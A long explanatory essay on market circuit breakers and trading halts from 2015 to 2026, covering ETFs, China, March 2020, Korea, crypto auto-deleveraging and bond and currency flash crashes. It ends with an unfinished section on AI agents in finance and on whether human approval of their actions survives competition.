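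Exchanges halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times that day. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate that exchange-traded funds accounted for more than 1,000 of these halts, or about 85%. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that 327 funds and similar products were halted, which works out to about three halts each on average.

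Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. Market makers normally prevent this. If a fund holds ten shares worth $10 each and its own price drops to $80, a market maker buys the fund, sells the ten shares for $100, and keeps the $20 difference. But the market maker has to know what the ten shares are worth and be able to sell them.

That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards against extreme selling kept nearly half of the underlying securities from trading at the open, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. If five of a fund's ten shares have not opened, a market maker can only guess at the fund's value, so it bids well below its guess. It may bid even less because the fund itself could stop trading just after it buys. Each halt protected investors in one security but made related securities harder to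 price.

Late openings in New York can't be the whole explanation, because the SEC also found extreme swings in a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100, an index of shares listed on Nasdaq. The price bands did poorly on two measures that day. Some of the trouble moved from shares to the funds that held them, and the prices of those funds became less accurate.

The SEC's staff also pointed to the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges, according to Katten. The exchanges later agreed on common rules for reopening a share after a pause. If buy and sell orders would match only at a price outside a set range, the listing exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the range. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), other exchanges wait until the listing exchange has reopened the share. Before this change, a share could resume trading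 on one exchange at a price that the listing exchange's auction would have shown to be wrong.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices in 2015. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

The index passed both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. After the 15-minute halt, it took seven minutes to reach the 7% threshold. On 7 January it passed both again, and the session lasted 30 minutes, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day, its fourth day in force.

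Investors probably sold during those seven minutes because they expected the market to close. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had little time. Some observers had suspected the same of investors in New York in October 1997. But two days are not much evidence, and Chinese shares might have fallen as far without the rule.

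### How an approaching halt changes trading

Researchers call this pull towards the threshold the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows in theory how a halt can make prices less stable by causing traders to act earlier than they otherwise would. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen even if nobody panics.

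In the model, which the 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang describes in detail, investors disagree about what shares are worth, and optimists borrow money to buy extra shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell a few shares after each small fall and repay part of the loan. They can't sell during a halt, so if the shares lose much of their value before trading resumes, an optimist may owe more than the shares are worth.

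Optimists therefore want to sell shares to repay their loans before a halt begins. The buyers are pessimists, who pay only what they think the shares are worth, so the price drops. The drop makes a halt more likely, which gives the remaining optimists a stronger reason to sell.

In an example with invented numbers, a share closed at $100 yesterday, and trading will halt if the price falls to $93. After bad news, optimists think the share is worth $96 and pessimists think $90. In the model, the price without a circuit breaker is the average of these two valuations, weighted by each group's wealth. If the optimists own two-thirds of the wealth, the price is $94, which is above the threshold. With a circuit breaker, optimists start to sell as the price approaches $93. Once they have cut back so far that the two valuations have equal weight in the price, it reaches $93 and trading stops.

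Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* summarises the evidence from E-mini trades between 2013 and 2020. As the market neared a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading volume increased, and large downward moves became more likely. The model predicts this pattern, but markets generally become more volatile when they fall, so the circuit breaker may explain only part of it. The 2017 draft assumes that the market stays closed for the rest of the day, so its mechanism fits China's 7% threshold better than a 15-minute halt, during which a borrower has less to fear.

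Hui Chen, one of the researchers, concludes that thresholds should be wider in markets where prices normally move more, and by this standard China's were too tight.

### Four halts in March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in ten days at the start of the pandemic. It had stopped trading on only one day in the previous 32 years. The 7% threshold triggered all four halts.

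| Date in 2020 | Halt began | After trading resumed | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | Recovered somewhat, then fell | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | Opened lower, recovered, fell late in the day | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | Fell further, then recovered | −5.2% |

The index never fell by 13%, which would have triggered a second halt, so there was no rapid second halt like the one in China. But on three of the four days it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The halts did not prevent those losses, and should not have, because the economic news was terrible.

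The late fall on 16 March complicates the case for the magnet effect, because it suggests that news can produce the same pattern as fear of a halt. The fall began about 35 minutes before the close, after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. From 3:25 pm, a 13% fall would no longer have halted trading, so sellers had no halt to fear, but the index still dropped to within about one percentage point of that threshold.

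The MWCB Working Group concluded that the circuit breaker had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. After each reopening, prices soon became about as stable as on other volatile days that spring. But the group consisted of the exchanges that run the circuit breaker and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, and it couldn't observe what would have happened without the halts. Prices are usually most volatile just after the open and then settle down, so any morning halt would have looked useful.

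The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade group, also found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts. Traders tended to hold back just before a halt, contrary to the magnet effect. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the open, one of them after a single second, so there was hardly any earlier trading in which the effect could have appeared. Spreads widened after the halts, according to Investment Executive. Chen is more sceptical. He saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped functioning as it approached the threshold, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

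Exchange-traded funds traded much more smoothly than in August 2015, and their prices largely stabilized after the reopenings. The new reopening procedure may have helped, and so may the market-wide halts, which stopped trading in a fund and the shares it holds at the same time. The price bands for individual securities still caused some problems. After most of the reopenings, more securities hit the upper edge of their band than the lower one, so the resulting pauses interrupted more recoveries than falls.

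### Korea in 2026

South Korea's exchange has used its circuit breaker much more often. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes the rule. If the main index, the KOSPI, stays more than 8% below its previous close for over a minute, trading stops for 20 minutes and resumes with a ten-minute auction. The same happens at 15%, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

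The halt on 28 July was the seventh of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Five of the seven had come since 8 June. The reported causes included doubts about spending on AI, fear of higher US interest rates, and fighting between the United States and Iran.

On 23 June the KOSPI lost 9.99%, and the two largest chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, each lost more than 12%. The index fell about two percentage points further after triggering the halt, but remained far from the 15% threshold. By 21 July the index was 26% below its peak, according to *跌停潮之后* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article attributes the severity of the Korean fall to the two chipmakers' large weight in the index, small investors who followed the trend, and products that multiply gains and losses.

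A 20-minute halt changes none of these causes. The Korean halts may have prevented some panic within a day, but they did not end the decline over the following weeks. The index had more than doubled between January and the start of the fall. In a market that volatile, an 8% threshold may be too tight by Chen's standard, although nobody has yet published a proper test of the 2026 halts.

The Huxiu article also proposes that China try circuit breakers again, with several graded thresholds and a trial of auctions as a cooling-off period partway through a large fall. Auctions would let investors keep trading at intervals, so they would have less reason to rush to sell before a complete halt.

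### Studies of pauses in single shares

Market-wide halts are too rare for good statistics, but exchanges pause individual shares thousands of times a year. Choosing a comparison is still difficult, because exchanges pause a share when its price is moving sharply. That share will look more volatile than others whether or not the pause helps.

In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) compare pauses on Nasdaq with similar price moves from before the pauses existed. The working-paper version (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) covers 195 pauses between June 2010 and June 2014 in shares with enough trading to measure. They matched each pause with price moves of more than 5% within five minutes in the same share between January 2009 and May 2010, 1,755 moves in all, and compared how trading changed around the two kinds of event.

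Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, object that trading itself changed between those periods. They studied the 500 largest companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021, using the fact that the exchange sets the same limit in yen for all shares within a price range. If the limit were 50 yen for every share between 1,000 and 1,500 yen, a 1,000-yen share could move 5% before it paused, but a 1,500-yen share only 3.3%. The same news might then pause one and not the other because of their prices alone. Comparing such shares isolates the effect of the pause much better than comparing two periods.

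Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, compared trading before and after each of 8,896 halts on European exchanges from April to December 2016. This is the weakest of the three designs, because a burst of volatility usually fades even without a halt.

| Study | Volatility after the pause | Spreads after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Hautsch and Horvath, Nasdaq | About twice as high for 30 minutes | About 20% wider for an hour |
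| Kasahara and Yamada, Tokyo | Lower | Narrower |
| Guillaumie and colleagues, Europe | Lower | Wider |

The results from Nasdaq and Tokyo may both be right, because the pauses are different. Most of Tokyo's happen at the morning open, when there is no continuous trading to interrupt. They end as soon as enough orders arrive on the other side, after a median of three minutes, while a US pause lasts at least five. Tokyo's pauses also helped less for volatile shares that had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling, which are the conditions in which regulators most want them to work.

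All three studies are more favourable on the accuracy of prices, but in the Nasdaq sample, pauses improved accuracy only after sharp rises. Two minutes after a sharp rise without a pause, the eventual change in price was still about 9% larger than the change so far. With a pause, this gap disappeared within the first minute. After sharp falls, prices adjusted about equally well with or without a pause.

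Hautsch and Horvath also found signs of the magnet effect. In the half hour before a pause, volatility was already higher than in the comparison group, and spreads were about 10% wider. Traders also offered more shares near the best prices, perhaps because they expected a pause to protect them if the price kept moving. The prospect of a pause thus seems to make some traders rush to trade and others more willing to trade against the price move.

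The European study has the best evidence on whether trouble moves to other exchanges. Many European shares trade on several exchanges. When the main one halted, the others could stay open, but trading on them nearly stopped because investors waited for the price from the main exchange's auction. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. In the flash crash, by contrast, sellers' orders went to whichever exchanges were still trading. The difference may be that European investors were less desperate to sell on most of the days in the sample.

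### What people do during a halt

Regulators usually justify halts by saying they give investors time to take in information and reconsider. Five minutes is long enough for a person to read the news and cancel an order, and 15 minutes is enough to call a colleague and agree on a plan. In the flash crash, a 15-minute halt at 2:45 pm might have let someone at the fund company stop its selling program about halfway through.

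The Nasdaq data suggest that people play little part in setting the price during a single-share pause. The order book stays open, so Hautsch and Horvath could calculate the price at which the waiting orders would have traded at each moment. That price generally settled within the first minute, which leaves very little time for someone to find out what happened. Programs, or people already watching the share, probably entered most of the orders that affected the price. Hautsch and Horvath suggest that pauses could be shorter without losing much of their benefit.

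When several securities are paused at once, market makers also have less time to deal with each pause. On 24 August 2015, a market maker active in all of the halted funds would have faced more than 1,000 separate halts, most of them in funds whose value nobody could calculate reliably.

The March 2020 halts involved people more directly. Each time, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses before the index had fallen 7%, and kept it open until every share was trading again. The stock exchanges halted automatically, but CME's staff stopped the futures by hand when they heard the announcement. They took about a minute, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in that time. This human delay was tolerable because a minute mattered little in a 15-minute halt.

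People also learned from one halt to the next. Firms were initially unsure how different exchanges handled orders during a halt, but by the fourth halt this was no longer much of a problem. Shares reopened fastest after that halt, partly because prices had fallen gradually and all the shares had already been trading that day. On the New York Stock Exchange, designated market makers still had a duty to help run the reopening auctions. The exchange credits them with reliable results, though it also uses them as a selling point.

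A circuit breaker gives people time to stop an automated system, but trading resumes on schedule whether or not anyone uses that time. If nobody at a firm is watching, its programs wait 15 minutes and then continue. A halt can therefore restore human judgement only at firms that still employ people who understand what their systems are doing. The trading firms' own pauses in the flash crash were stricter, because a person had to decide whether to restart the program.

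### Limits for overnight trading

US circuit breakers apply during the regular trading day, from 9:30 am to 4 pm. Outside those hours there is no coordinated halt, according to the trading firm Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*, but exchanges are preparing to trade nearly around the clock. The SEC held a roundtable on 17 September 2026 about how to introduce 24-hour trading while protecting investors. Traders Magazine's *SEC Announces Roundtable on Preparations for 24-Hour Trading* (2026) had announced the event in July.

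Participants warned that proposed price limits could leave shares trading at unrealistic values (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*). Suppose a share closes at $100 and cannot trade below $90 overnight. At midnight the company admits to fraud, and investors decide the share is worth $60. Sellers queue at $90, nobody buys, and the last traded price stays far too high until morning. Without a limit, however, a mistaken order at 3 am might move the price drastically, because few people are there to trade against it.

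Futures already trade overnight, and they show that the concern is realistic. In March 2020 CME limited overnight falls in the E-mini to 5%, and the contract hit that limit before each of the first three market-wide halts. The futures price could then go no lower, but SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, kept trading before the open. Its price range was nearly 10% on the morning of 16 March, compared with an average of 0.66% in January. The limit had moved price discovery to SPY. One second after the stock market opened, the index was down 7%.

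CME changed the rule in October 2020. The overnight limit is now 7%, the same as the first threshold for shares, and a second limit of 3.5% adjusts as prices move. After a market-wide halt, the futures also restart five minutes before the shares, so that traders have a price to work from.

Optiver wants to go further: it would replace the fixed overnight limit with a halt and a reopening, as in the daytime, and coordinate futures and shares before the open. A halt followed by an auction would let the price in the fraud example fall to $60 in stages and still give people a chance to catch a mistaken order. But it is hard to find enough traders for an auction in the middle of the night.

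Overnight trading could also bring back the competitive problem that common halts solved. If each exchange set its own limits, those with tight limits would lose orders to those with looser ones whenever prices moved sharply, as the New York Stock Exchange may have in 2010 when it went into slow mode. A common rule would prevent this, but the exchanges would need to agree on it before they start competing for overnight business.

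## 2014 to 2026: crashes in markets without a common circuit breaker

US share exchanges must all halt trading together when prices fall far enough, but no such rule covers the whole market for US government bonds, currencies or cryptocurrencies. Trading platforms in those markets decide largely for themselves whether to halt, so crashes there show which safeguards platforms adopt when no common one is required.

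### Twelve minutes in US government bonds

Banks and trading firms trade US government bonds, called Treasuries, on electronic platforms such as BrokerTec and eSpeed. They also trade futures on the bonds at exchanges that CME Group owns in Chicago. On the morning of 15 October 2014, prices in both markets rose sharply and came back down within twelve minutes.

Staff from five public bodies, including the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated the swing in Treasury prices on 15 October 2014. The U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015) describes the swing in terms of yields, which fall when bond prices rise. The ten-year yield dropped from 2.02% at 9:33 to 1.86% just after 9:39, equivalent to a price rise of about 1.4%, and was back at 1.99% five minutes later. Over the whole day it moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. The range had been wider on only three days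 since 1998, and there was major policy news on each of them. The only notable news on 15 October was a slightly weak retail sales report, released an hour before the swing. The investigators found no single cause and no mistaken or exceptionally large trade.

Firms that trade their own money, almost entirely by program, accounted for more than half of the day's volume. While prices were rising, their share reached 73.5% in ten-year bonds and 68.4% in the matching futures. Banks relied much more on people, and programs made only about a third of their trades in ten-year futures, compared with 95% of the trading firms'.

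Both groups reduced their risk. The trading firms kept their spreads narrow but offered to trade smaller amounts, while the banks widened their spreads and at times offered almost no bonds for sale. Some participants switched off their automated quotes and traded by hand or by voice. As before, firms had kept a human check that no common rule required, and using it left fewer offers for everyone else. The amount available to trade fell to about a fifth of normal. But prices moved without gaps, unlike Accenture's share price in 2010, and the platforms cancelled no trades.

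The futures exchange had circuit breakers, kill switches, and limits on the price and size of orders. The bond platforms had some of these controls but no circuit breaker. Trading continued on both throughout. After 2014, the public bodies recommended more study and better monitoring, but no common halt. In December 2014, CME added price limits to some of its interest-rate futures to deter sharp moves when there are few orders in the book. It still uses such controls, which paused some short-term interest-rate futures for two minutes in March 2023, according to *Trading of certain SOFR, Fed funds products briefly halted on Wednesday* (Barbuscia, 2023).

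### The pound at midnight

Currencies have no central exchange. Banks trade directly with customers and with each other on many platforms, and CME's currency futures are a small part of total currency trading. Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar in less than a minute, then regained most of the loss within ten minutes.

Central banks studied the crash through the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Its *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) lists the quiet hour, sales by traders hedging options, and stop-loss orders as causes. It also finds that staff on duty knew too little about which algorithms suited the conditions, which appears to have made the fall worse. These staff also had lower risk limits than the usual sterling traders. Some of the people present were therefore poorly placed to keep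 trading through a crash.

According to the study's timeline, as reported in Business Insider India's *Inexperienced traders and electronic trading systems helped caused the pound's 'flash crash'* (2017), the pound first fell 0.85% in eight seconds. CME's system then paused trading in sterling futures for ten seconds. At that point, spreads widened sharply in the spot market, where traders exchange the currencies themselves. The pound dropped from $1.24 to $1.22, and within 30 seconds it was at $1.20.

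Some banks use the futures price to guide their bids for pounds. A bank that sees futures at $1.2400 may bid $1.2399. If the futures price freezes during a fall, the bank can't tell whether the next price will be $1.24 or $1.22, so it may bid much lower or stop bidding. New York's slow mode may have hurt sellers on other exchanges in a similar way in 2010.

Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) estimated in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* that the observed selling should have moved the price by 1.03% to 2.87%. The first 1.8% of the fall fits this estimate, but the rest was far too large for the selling alone to explain. They mention the futures pause as one possible reason but say it is hard to know how much it contributed. The timing isn't conclusive, because the rapid fall that triggered the pause would have widened spreads anyway.

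Banks' withdrawal is better documented. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) covers currency derivatives traded directly between firms. Dealers' trading in these derivatives fell from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million, and investment banks' spreads widened to 60 times their normal level. Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders kept trading, and the market share of such firms rose from 35% to 98%, but they traded too little to stop sterling's fall.

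Afterwards, nobody had the authority to decide how low the pound had gone, which mattered to customers whose orders depended on the price. According to *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion*, a group of banks sought to set the low at $1.18, although some trades had taken place at $1.13. Officials addressed the crash in a code of conduct for currency traders, which covers how firms should supervise algorithms and determine the low point of a crash but did not create a common trading halt. The yen also had a flash crash in 2019, which Sinclair (2019), in *Anatomy of flash events*, describes as slower and much less extreme.

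### Eleven hours without prices from Chicago

A cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago on 28 November 2025 shut down CME's markets for about 11 hours, which provided a better test of how much currency traders depend on the futures. *How resilient are decentralised markets?* (Barthe, Frei and Maag, 2026) found that currency trading continued through banks and other platforms but cost much more, mainly because the futures prices were missing.

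The outage also shut down EBS, the main platform for trading euros against dollars, which could have raised costs by itself. Comparing currencies helps to separate this effect from that of losing CME futures. John reports in *Currency trading costs jumped during November's CME outage, SNB report says* that spreads for euros against dollars grew to three to eight times their normal width. The pound trades mostly on a rival platform that stayed open, yet its spreads still widened by a factor of two to five. Currencies that trade on that rival platform and have no CME futures were unaffected.

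*CME outage sparks FX soul search* puts the volume of currency futures at only about 2% of the trading they guide, so a small venue can set the price that others rely on. Lambert (2026), a trade columnist, agrees with the study's broad findings in *The Last Look…* and writes that the market functioned without issue. Customers could trade all day, though at a higher cost. The outage lasted 11 hours and the 2016 pause only ten seconds, so the outage is little guide to the size of the effect in 2016, but it makes the explanation considerably more plausible.

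### How crypto exchanges close losing positions

Most crypto trading uses perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Traders put up a fraction of a position's value as collateral. Some exchanges allow positions of up to 125 times the collateral, while CME's stock-index futures allow roughly 10 to 15 times.

Suppose Ann puts up $1,000 as collateral and buys contracts on 100 coins at $100 each, a position worth $10,000. If the price falls to $90, her loss equals her collateral. The exchange's program starts closing her position before then, at $91. This forced sale, called a liquidation, happens without any person approving it. It pushes the price down further, which can trigger the liquidation of other traders.

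If the price drops straight to $88, Ann loses $1,200, which is $200 more than she put up. An insurance fund normally covers the $200. If the fund runs out, the exchange takes the money from traders who are winning, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. It closes their positions at $90, the price at which Ann's collateral ran out, instead of at the market price of $88.

Most exchanges choose whose positions to close by multiplying each trader's profit by their leverage, the size of the position relative to the collateral. In this example, Ben and Carla have each bet that the price of 100 coins will fall.

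| Trader | Sold at | Profit at $88 | Leverage | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | $100 | $1,200 | 10 | 12,000 | Closed at $90, keeps $1,000 |
| Carla | $108 | $2,000 | 2 | 4,000 | Keeps the position |

Ben pays Ann's whole $200. If the exchange divided the cost in proportion to profits, he would pay $75 and Carla $125. Ben may also have held 100 actual coins and used the contract to protect himself against a fall in their price. If so, he has now lost that protection, and selling the coins to reduce his risk would push the price down further.

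*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) traces the procedure to the exchange Huobi in 2015. Before that, people at the exchanges decided how to share out such losses. BitMEX introduced the ranking formula by 2016, and Binance adopted it in 2019. Exchanges that handle well over 95% of perpetual futures trading now use it. Clearing houses in traditional markets still generally handle such losses by hand, and members who disagree can go to court.

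Crypto exchanges have therefore removed a human check, but it is less clear whether competition was the motive. Prices move around the clock, and an exchange would need to close positions before its losses grow even if it had no rivals. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* adds that exchanges prefer the procedure to defaulting or to taking money back from customers later.

### 10 October 2025

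On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14% from the day's high, to about $104,800, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Smaller coins fell much further. On Binance, the Cosmos network's coin briefly fell from about $4 to a tenth of a cent, much as Accenture's shares did in the 2010 flash crash.

Exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of positions, the most on record at the time. A Financial Stability Institute paper cited by Proof of Talk calls this estimate a lower bound because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second. *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, published by the newsletter insights4vc, counts 1.62 million liquidated accounts and reports that Binance used about $188 million to cover bad debts.

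Several large exchanges turned to auto-deleveraging. Hyperliquid, whose records are public, used it more than 40 times and closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra calculates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the losses, and that Binance overused the procedure far more. He also proves, in a formal model, that no version of the procedure can always keep an exchange solvent, protect its revenue and treat traders fairly at the same time.

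The crypto critic Molly White points out that there was no pause across the exchanges. Market makers were also free to leave. Jenna Wright, in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*, argues that the market broadly passed the test because the damage stayed contained. She works for a company that runs trading platforms, but she is right that nothing on the scale of the 2022 failures followed. The exchanges' safeguards were designed to keep the exchanges solvent, not to give traders time or keep prices sensible, and they worked roughly as intended.

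Some customers apparently left Hyperliquid because of how it had done this. By the end of November, the value of open positions there had fallen by almost half, while the value at Binance had recovered to its earlier level. Critics blamed Hyperliquid's aggressive auto-deleveraging. But if Binance overused auto-deleveraging even more, customers were either punishing Hyperliquid because they could see its records and not Binance's, or leaving for other reasons.

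The loss of business did not lead to general reform. In February 2026, Chitra reported that virtually every centralised exchange, as well as Hyperliquid, still used the old ranking formula. It is also difficult to check how well exchanges now handle a crash. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of seven waves of liquidations between 2022 and 2025, notes that Binance no longer publishes its records of individual liquidations.

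### Which venues choose to stop

Rivalry explains part of this pattern. The currency market has hundreds of venues, and Finance Magnates' *The GBP Flash Crash* calls circuit breakers unworkable there for that reason. Bond platforms and crypto exchanges also have competitors selling the same thing. A venue that halted alone could lose its customers to the others. The competing venues did not halt in any of these markets. However, this evidence includes no platform that tried a halt and lost business. The closest case is still the New York Stock Exchange's slow mode.

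A crypto exchange has another reason to keep trading open, which is that a halt alone can bankrupt it even if every customer stays. Suppose it halts for five minutes when the coin is at $91, and the price on other exchanges falls to $85. Ann's position has now lost $1,500, so the exchange has a $500 shortfall instead of a $200 one.

CME, by contrast, has as little to lose from a pause as it did in 2010. US rules require all trading in a futures contract to take place on, or be reported to, the exchange that lists it, and rivals find it hard to attract trading to a similar contract. CurveGlobal, a London challenger in interest-rate futures, let customers trade free for almost a year and still closed (FOW, 2021). CME also has a reason to pause, because its own clearing house guarantees the trades and could lose money if prices become disorderly. After several ten-second pauses in share-index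 futures in 2018, CME said the pauses had let participants enter the market and prevented even sharper moves, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018).

CME's pauses are only partly voluntary, though. Since 2012, CFTC rules have required futures exchanges to have some way to pause trading, but each exchange chooses the conditions. The stop logic CME used in the flash crash is better evidence of a voluntary choice because it predates those rules.

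The rivalry explanation fits the London Stock Exchange badly. Other venues trade the same shares, yet the exchange halts trading at its own thresholds, as UK venues generally do, according to Markets Media. It can do this because traders on other venues tend to wait for the main exchange's price, which Guillaumie and colleagues called a hidden circuit breaker. Currency traders also depend on one exchange's price, but in 2016 many of them could not wait because stop-loss orders and options hedges had to go through whether or not the futures were trading. Whether a venue can safely halt alone therefore depends on both how many rivals it has and how urgently its customers need to trade.

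Hyperliquid is another case that doesn't fit well with the claim that competition pushes exchanges to remove checks. It competes with many exchanges, but it added emergency safeguards after a price spike in one coin and an attack through another. Its operators could intervene because a small group controls parts of the system. Chitra thinks a fully decentralised exchange could hardly have done the same.

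The recoveries raise a different problem, since neither explanation says whether a halt was needed.

| Event | Main move | Halt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries, 2014 | Ten-year yield down 0.16 points in six minutes | None | Most of it within five minutes |
| Sterling, 2016 | Down about 9% in under a minute | Futures only, ten seconds | Most of it within ten minutes |
| Crypto, 2025 | Bitcoin down more than 14% from the day's high | None across exchanges | Partial, after about half an hour of falling prices |

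Treasury prices reversed without any halt. Traders in the futures can see orders only at the ten best prices on each side. Around 9:39, as prices rose, several large sell orders in the 30-year contract became visible, and the reversal began at about the same time. The investigators don't claim that these orders caused it, but they suggest that prices can recover when buyers and sellers have left enough orders further from the current price. A halt might have prevented the worst prices in all three cases, but it wasn't necessary for a recovery. The quick rebound after CME's five-second pause in 2010 is therefore weaker evidence for circuit breakers than it seems on its own.

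### Crashes and new contracts in 2026

In November 2026 bitcoin crashed on only one order book, the Canadian dollar book at the exchange Kraken. The price fell to C$24,250, 71% below the price in US dollars, according to Basis Desk's *Kraken Upholds Trades After 71% BTC Flash Crash on CAD Pair* (2026). The book held too few orders that weekend. A price band like the one for US shares would have blocked the trades at those prices. Kraken let them all stand, which at least spared customers the uncertainty about cancellations that had driven firms out of the market in 2010.

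A broader fall was under way on 5 December. EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026) reports that bitcoin had lost 14% in 24 hours, about as much as in October 2025, but with only a fifth of the liquidations. Part of the difference is that bitcoin now costs less than half as much, so a position of the same number of coins is worth less. Traders may also have borrowed less.

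The Trump administration wants to bring perpetual futures to the United States. Executives at established exchanges warn of serious new risks, according to Reuters' *Trump administration's embrace of "perp" futures sets off risk alarms* (2026), although their exchanges would also face new competition. US futures exchanges must be able to pause trading, but similar contracts trade around the clock on exchanges abroad. If a US exchange paused during a crash, the price abroad could keep falling, and the US exchange's liquidation program would have to restart at whatever price the market abroad had reached.

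## 2023 to 2026: AI agents and the person who approves their actions

An AI agent chooses its own steps, whereas Knight's router and the fund company's selling program followed rules that people had written in advance. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a trading account, observes the result and plans again. A person can approve each step before the agent takes it, but writers on AI risk expect competition to remove this check.

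AI agents have been in wide use for only about three years, so there is much less evidence about them than about electronic markets. Most of it comes from surveys and from companies that sell agents.

### Agents in banks and trading firms

The most detailed figures for finance come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 answered questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports what those firms let agents do.

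| Use of agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support for decisions that people make | 80% |
| Actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Independent action, with human approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Independent action with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Firms could give more than one answer. The 2% is about two firms. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive tasks, such as executing trades or making payments, within the coming year.

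But the 2% understates how often agents act without approval. An agent that works within predefined rules may not need approval for each action. At firms with such agents, people have moved from approving actions to setting limits, as brokers did when they adopted pre-trade checks. The survey also counts firms rather than actions, so a bank whose agent sorts a few emails counts as much as one whose agent handles a million requests.

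Other surveys give much higher figures. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of all the firms had given agents autonomy. The gap is most likely because "autonomy" can include acting within predefined rules. "Use" is defined just as loosely. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) says 52% of firms were experimenting with agents, while the law firm Burges Salmon says around 21% had got beyond a pilot.

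Some of the largest trading firms still keep the decision with people. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) that summarises a Financial Times report. Small investors have moved faster. The trading app Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for agents by September 2026, a figure cited in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

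The four firms' caution is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because language models are slow. A model that needs seconds to reason about a trade can't compete in races that others win by microseconds. It competes with analysts and portfolio managers, who take minutes or days over a decision, so waiting for a person's approval is only a small disadvantage. The firms may also not trust the agents yet. Their policy will be a better test of the claim once agents make clearly more profitable decisions than the firms' staff do.

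Firms that use agents have patchy controls. Only about half of the firms in the UK survey reported continuous monitoring of their AI systems. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) found that 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI also reported a formal policy on governing it. In the paper's LinkedIn poll of finance professionals, 88% said their firm had no working rules for agents, but respondents chose to take part, so the figure does not reliably represent the industry.

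### Agents that pay

In payments, the person who approves a purchase is usually the customer. So far, people have used shopping agents mainly for recommendations and completed the payment themselves, but technology and payment companies are working to automate payment too. A customer could then tell an agent to keep the fridge full and never see the individual orders, consenting once to many purchases, probably with a spending limit. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA plans rules on how an agent proves its identity and how much authority a customer can hand over.

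Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These firms are adding a barrier while the technology spreads. The restrictions may protect customers, but they also keep possible competitors away from them.

The law is unsettled on who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing or sends money to a fraudster, and the answer will affect which checks remain. A confirmation step that prevents fraud saves the bank money if the bank has to compensate the customer. If the customer bears the loss, the bank gains less from the step and may lose business to a rival with a smoother service.

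### The Bank of England on human approval

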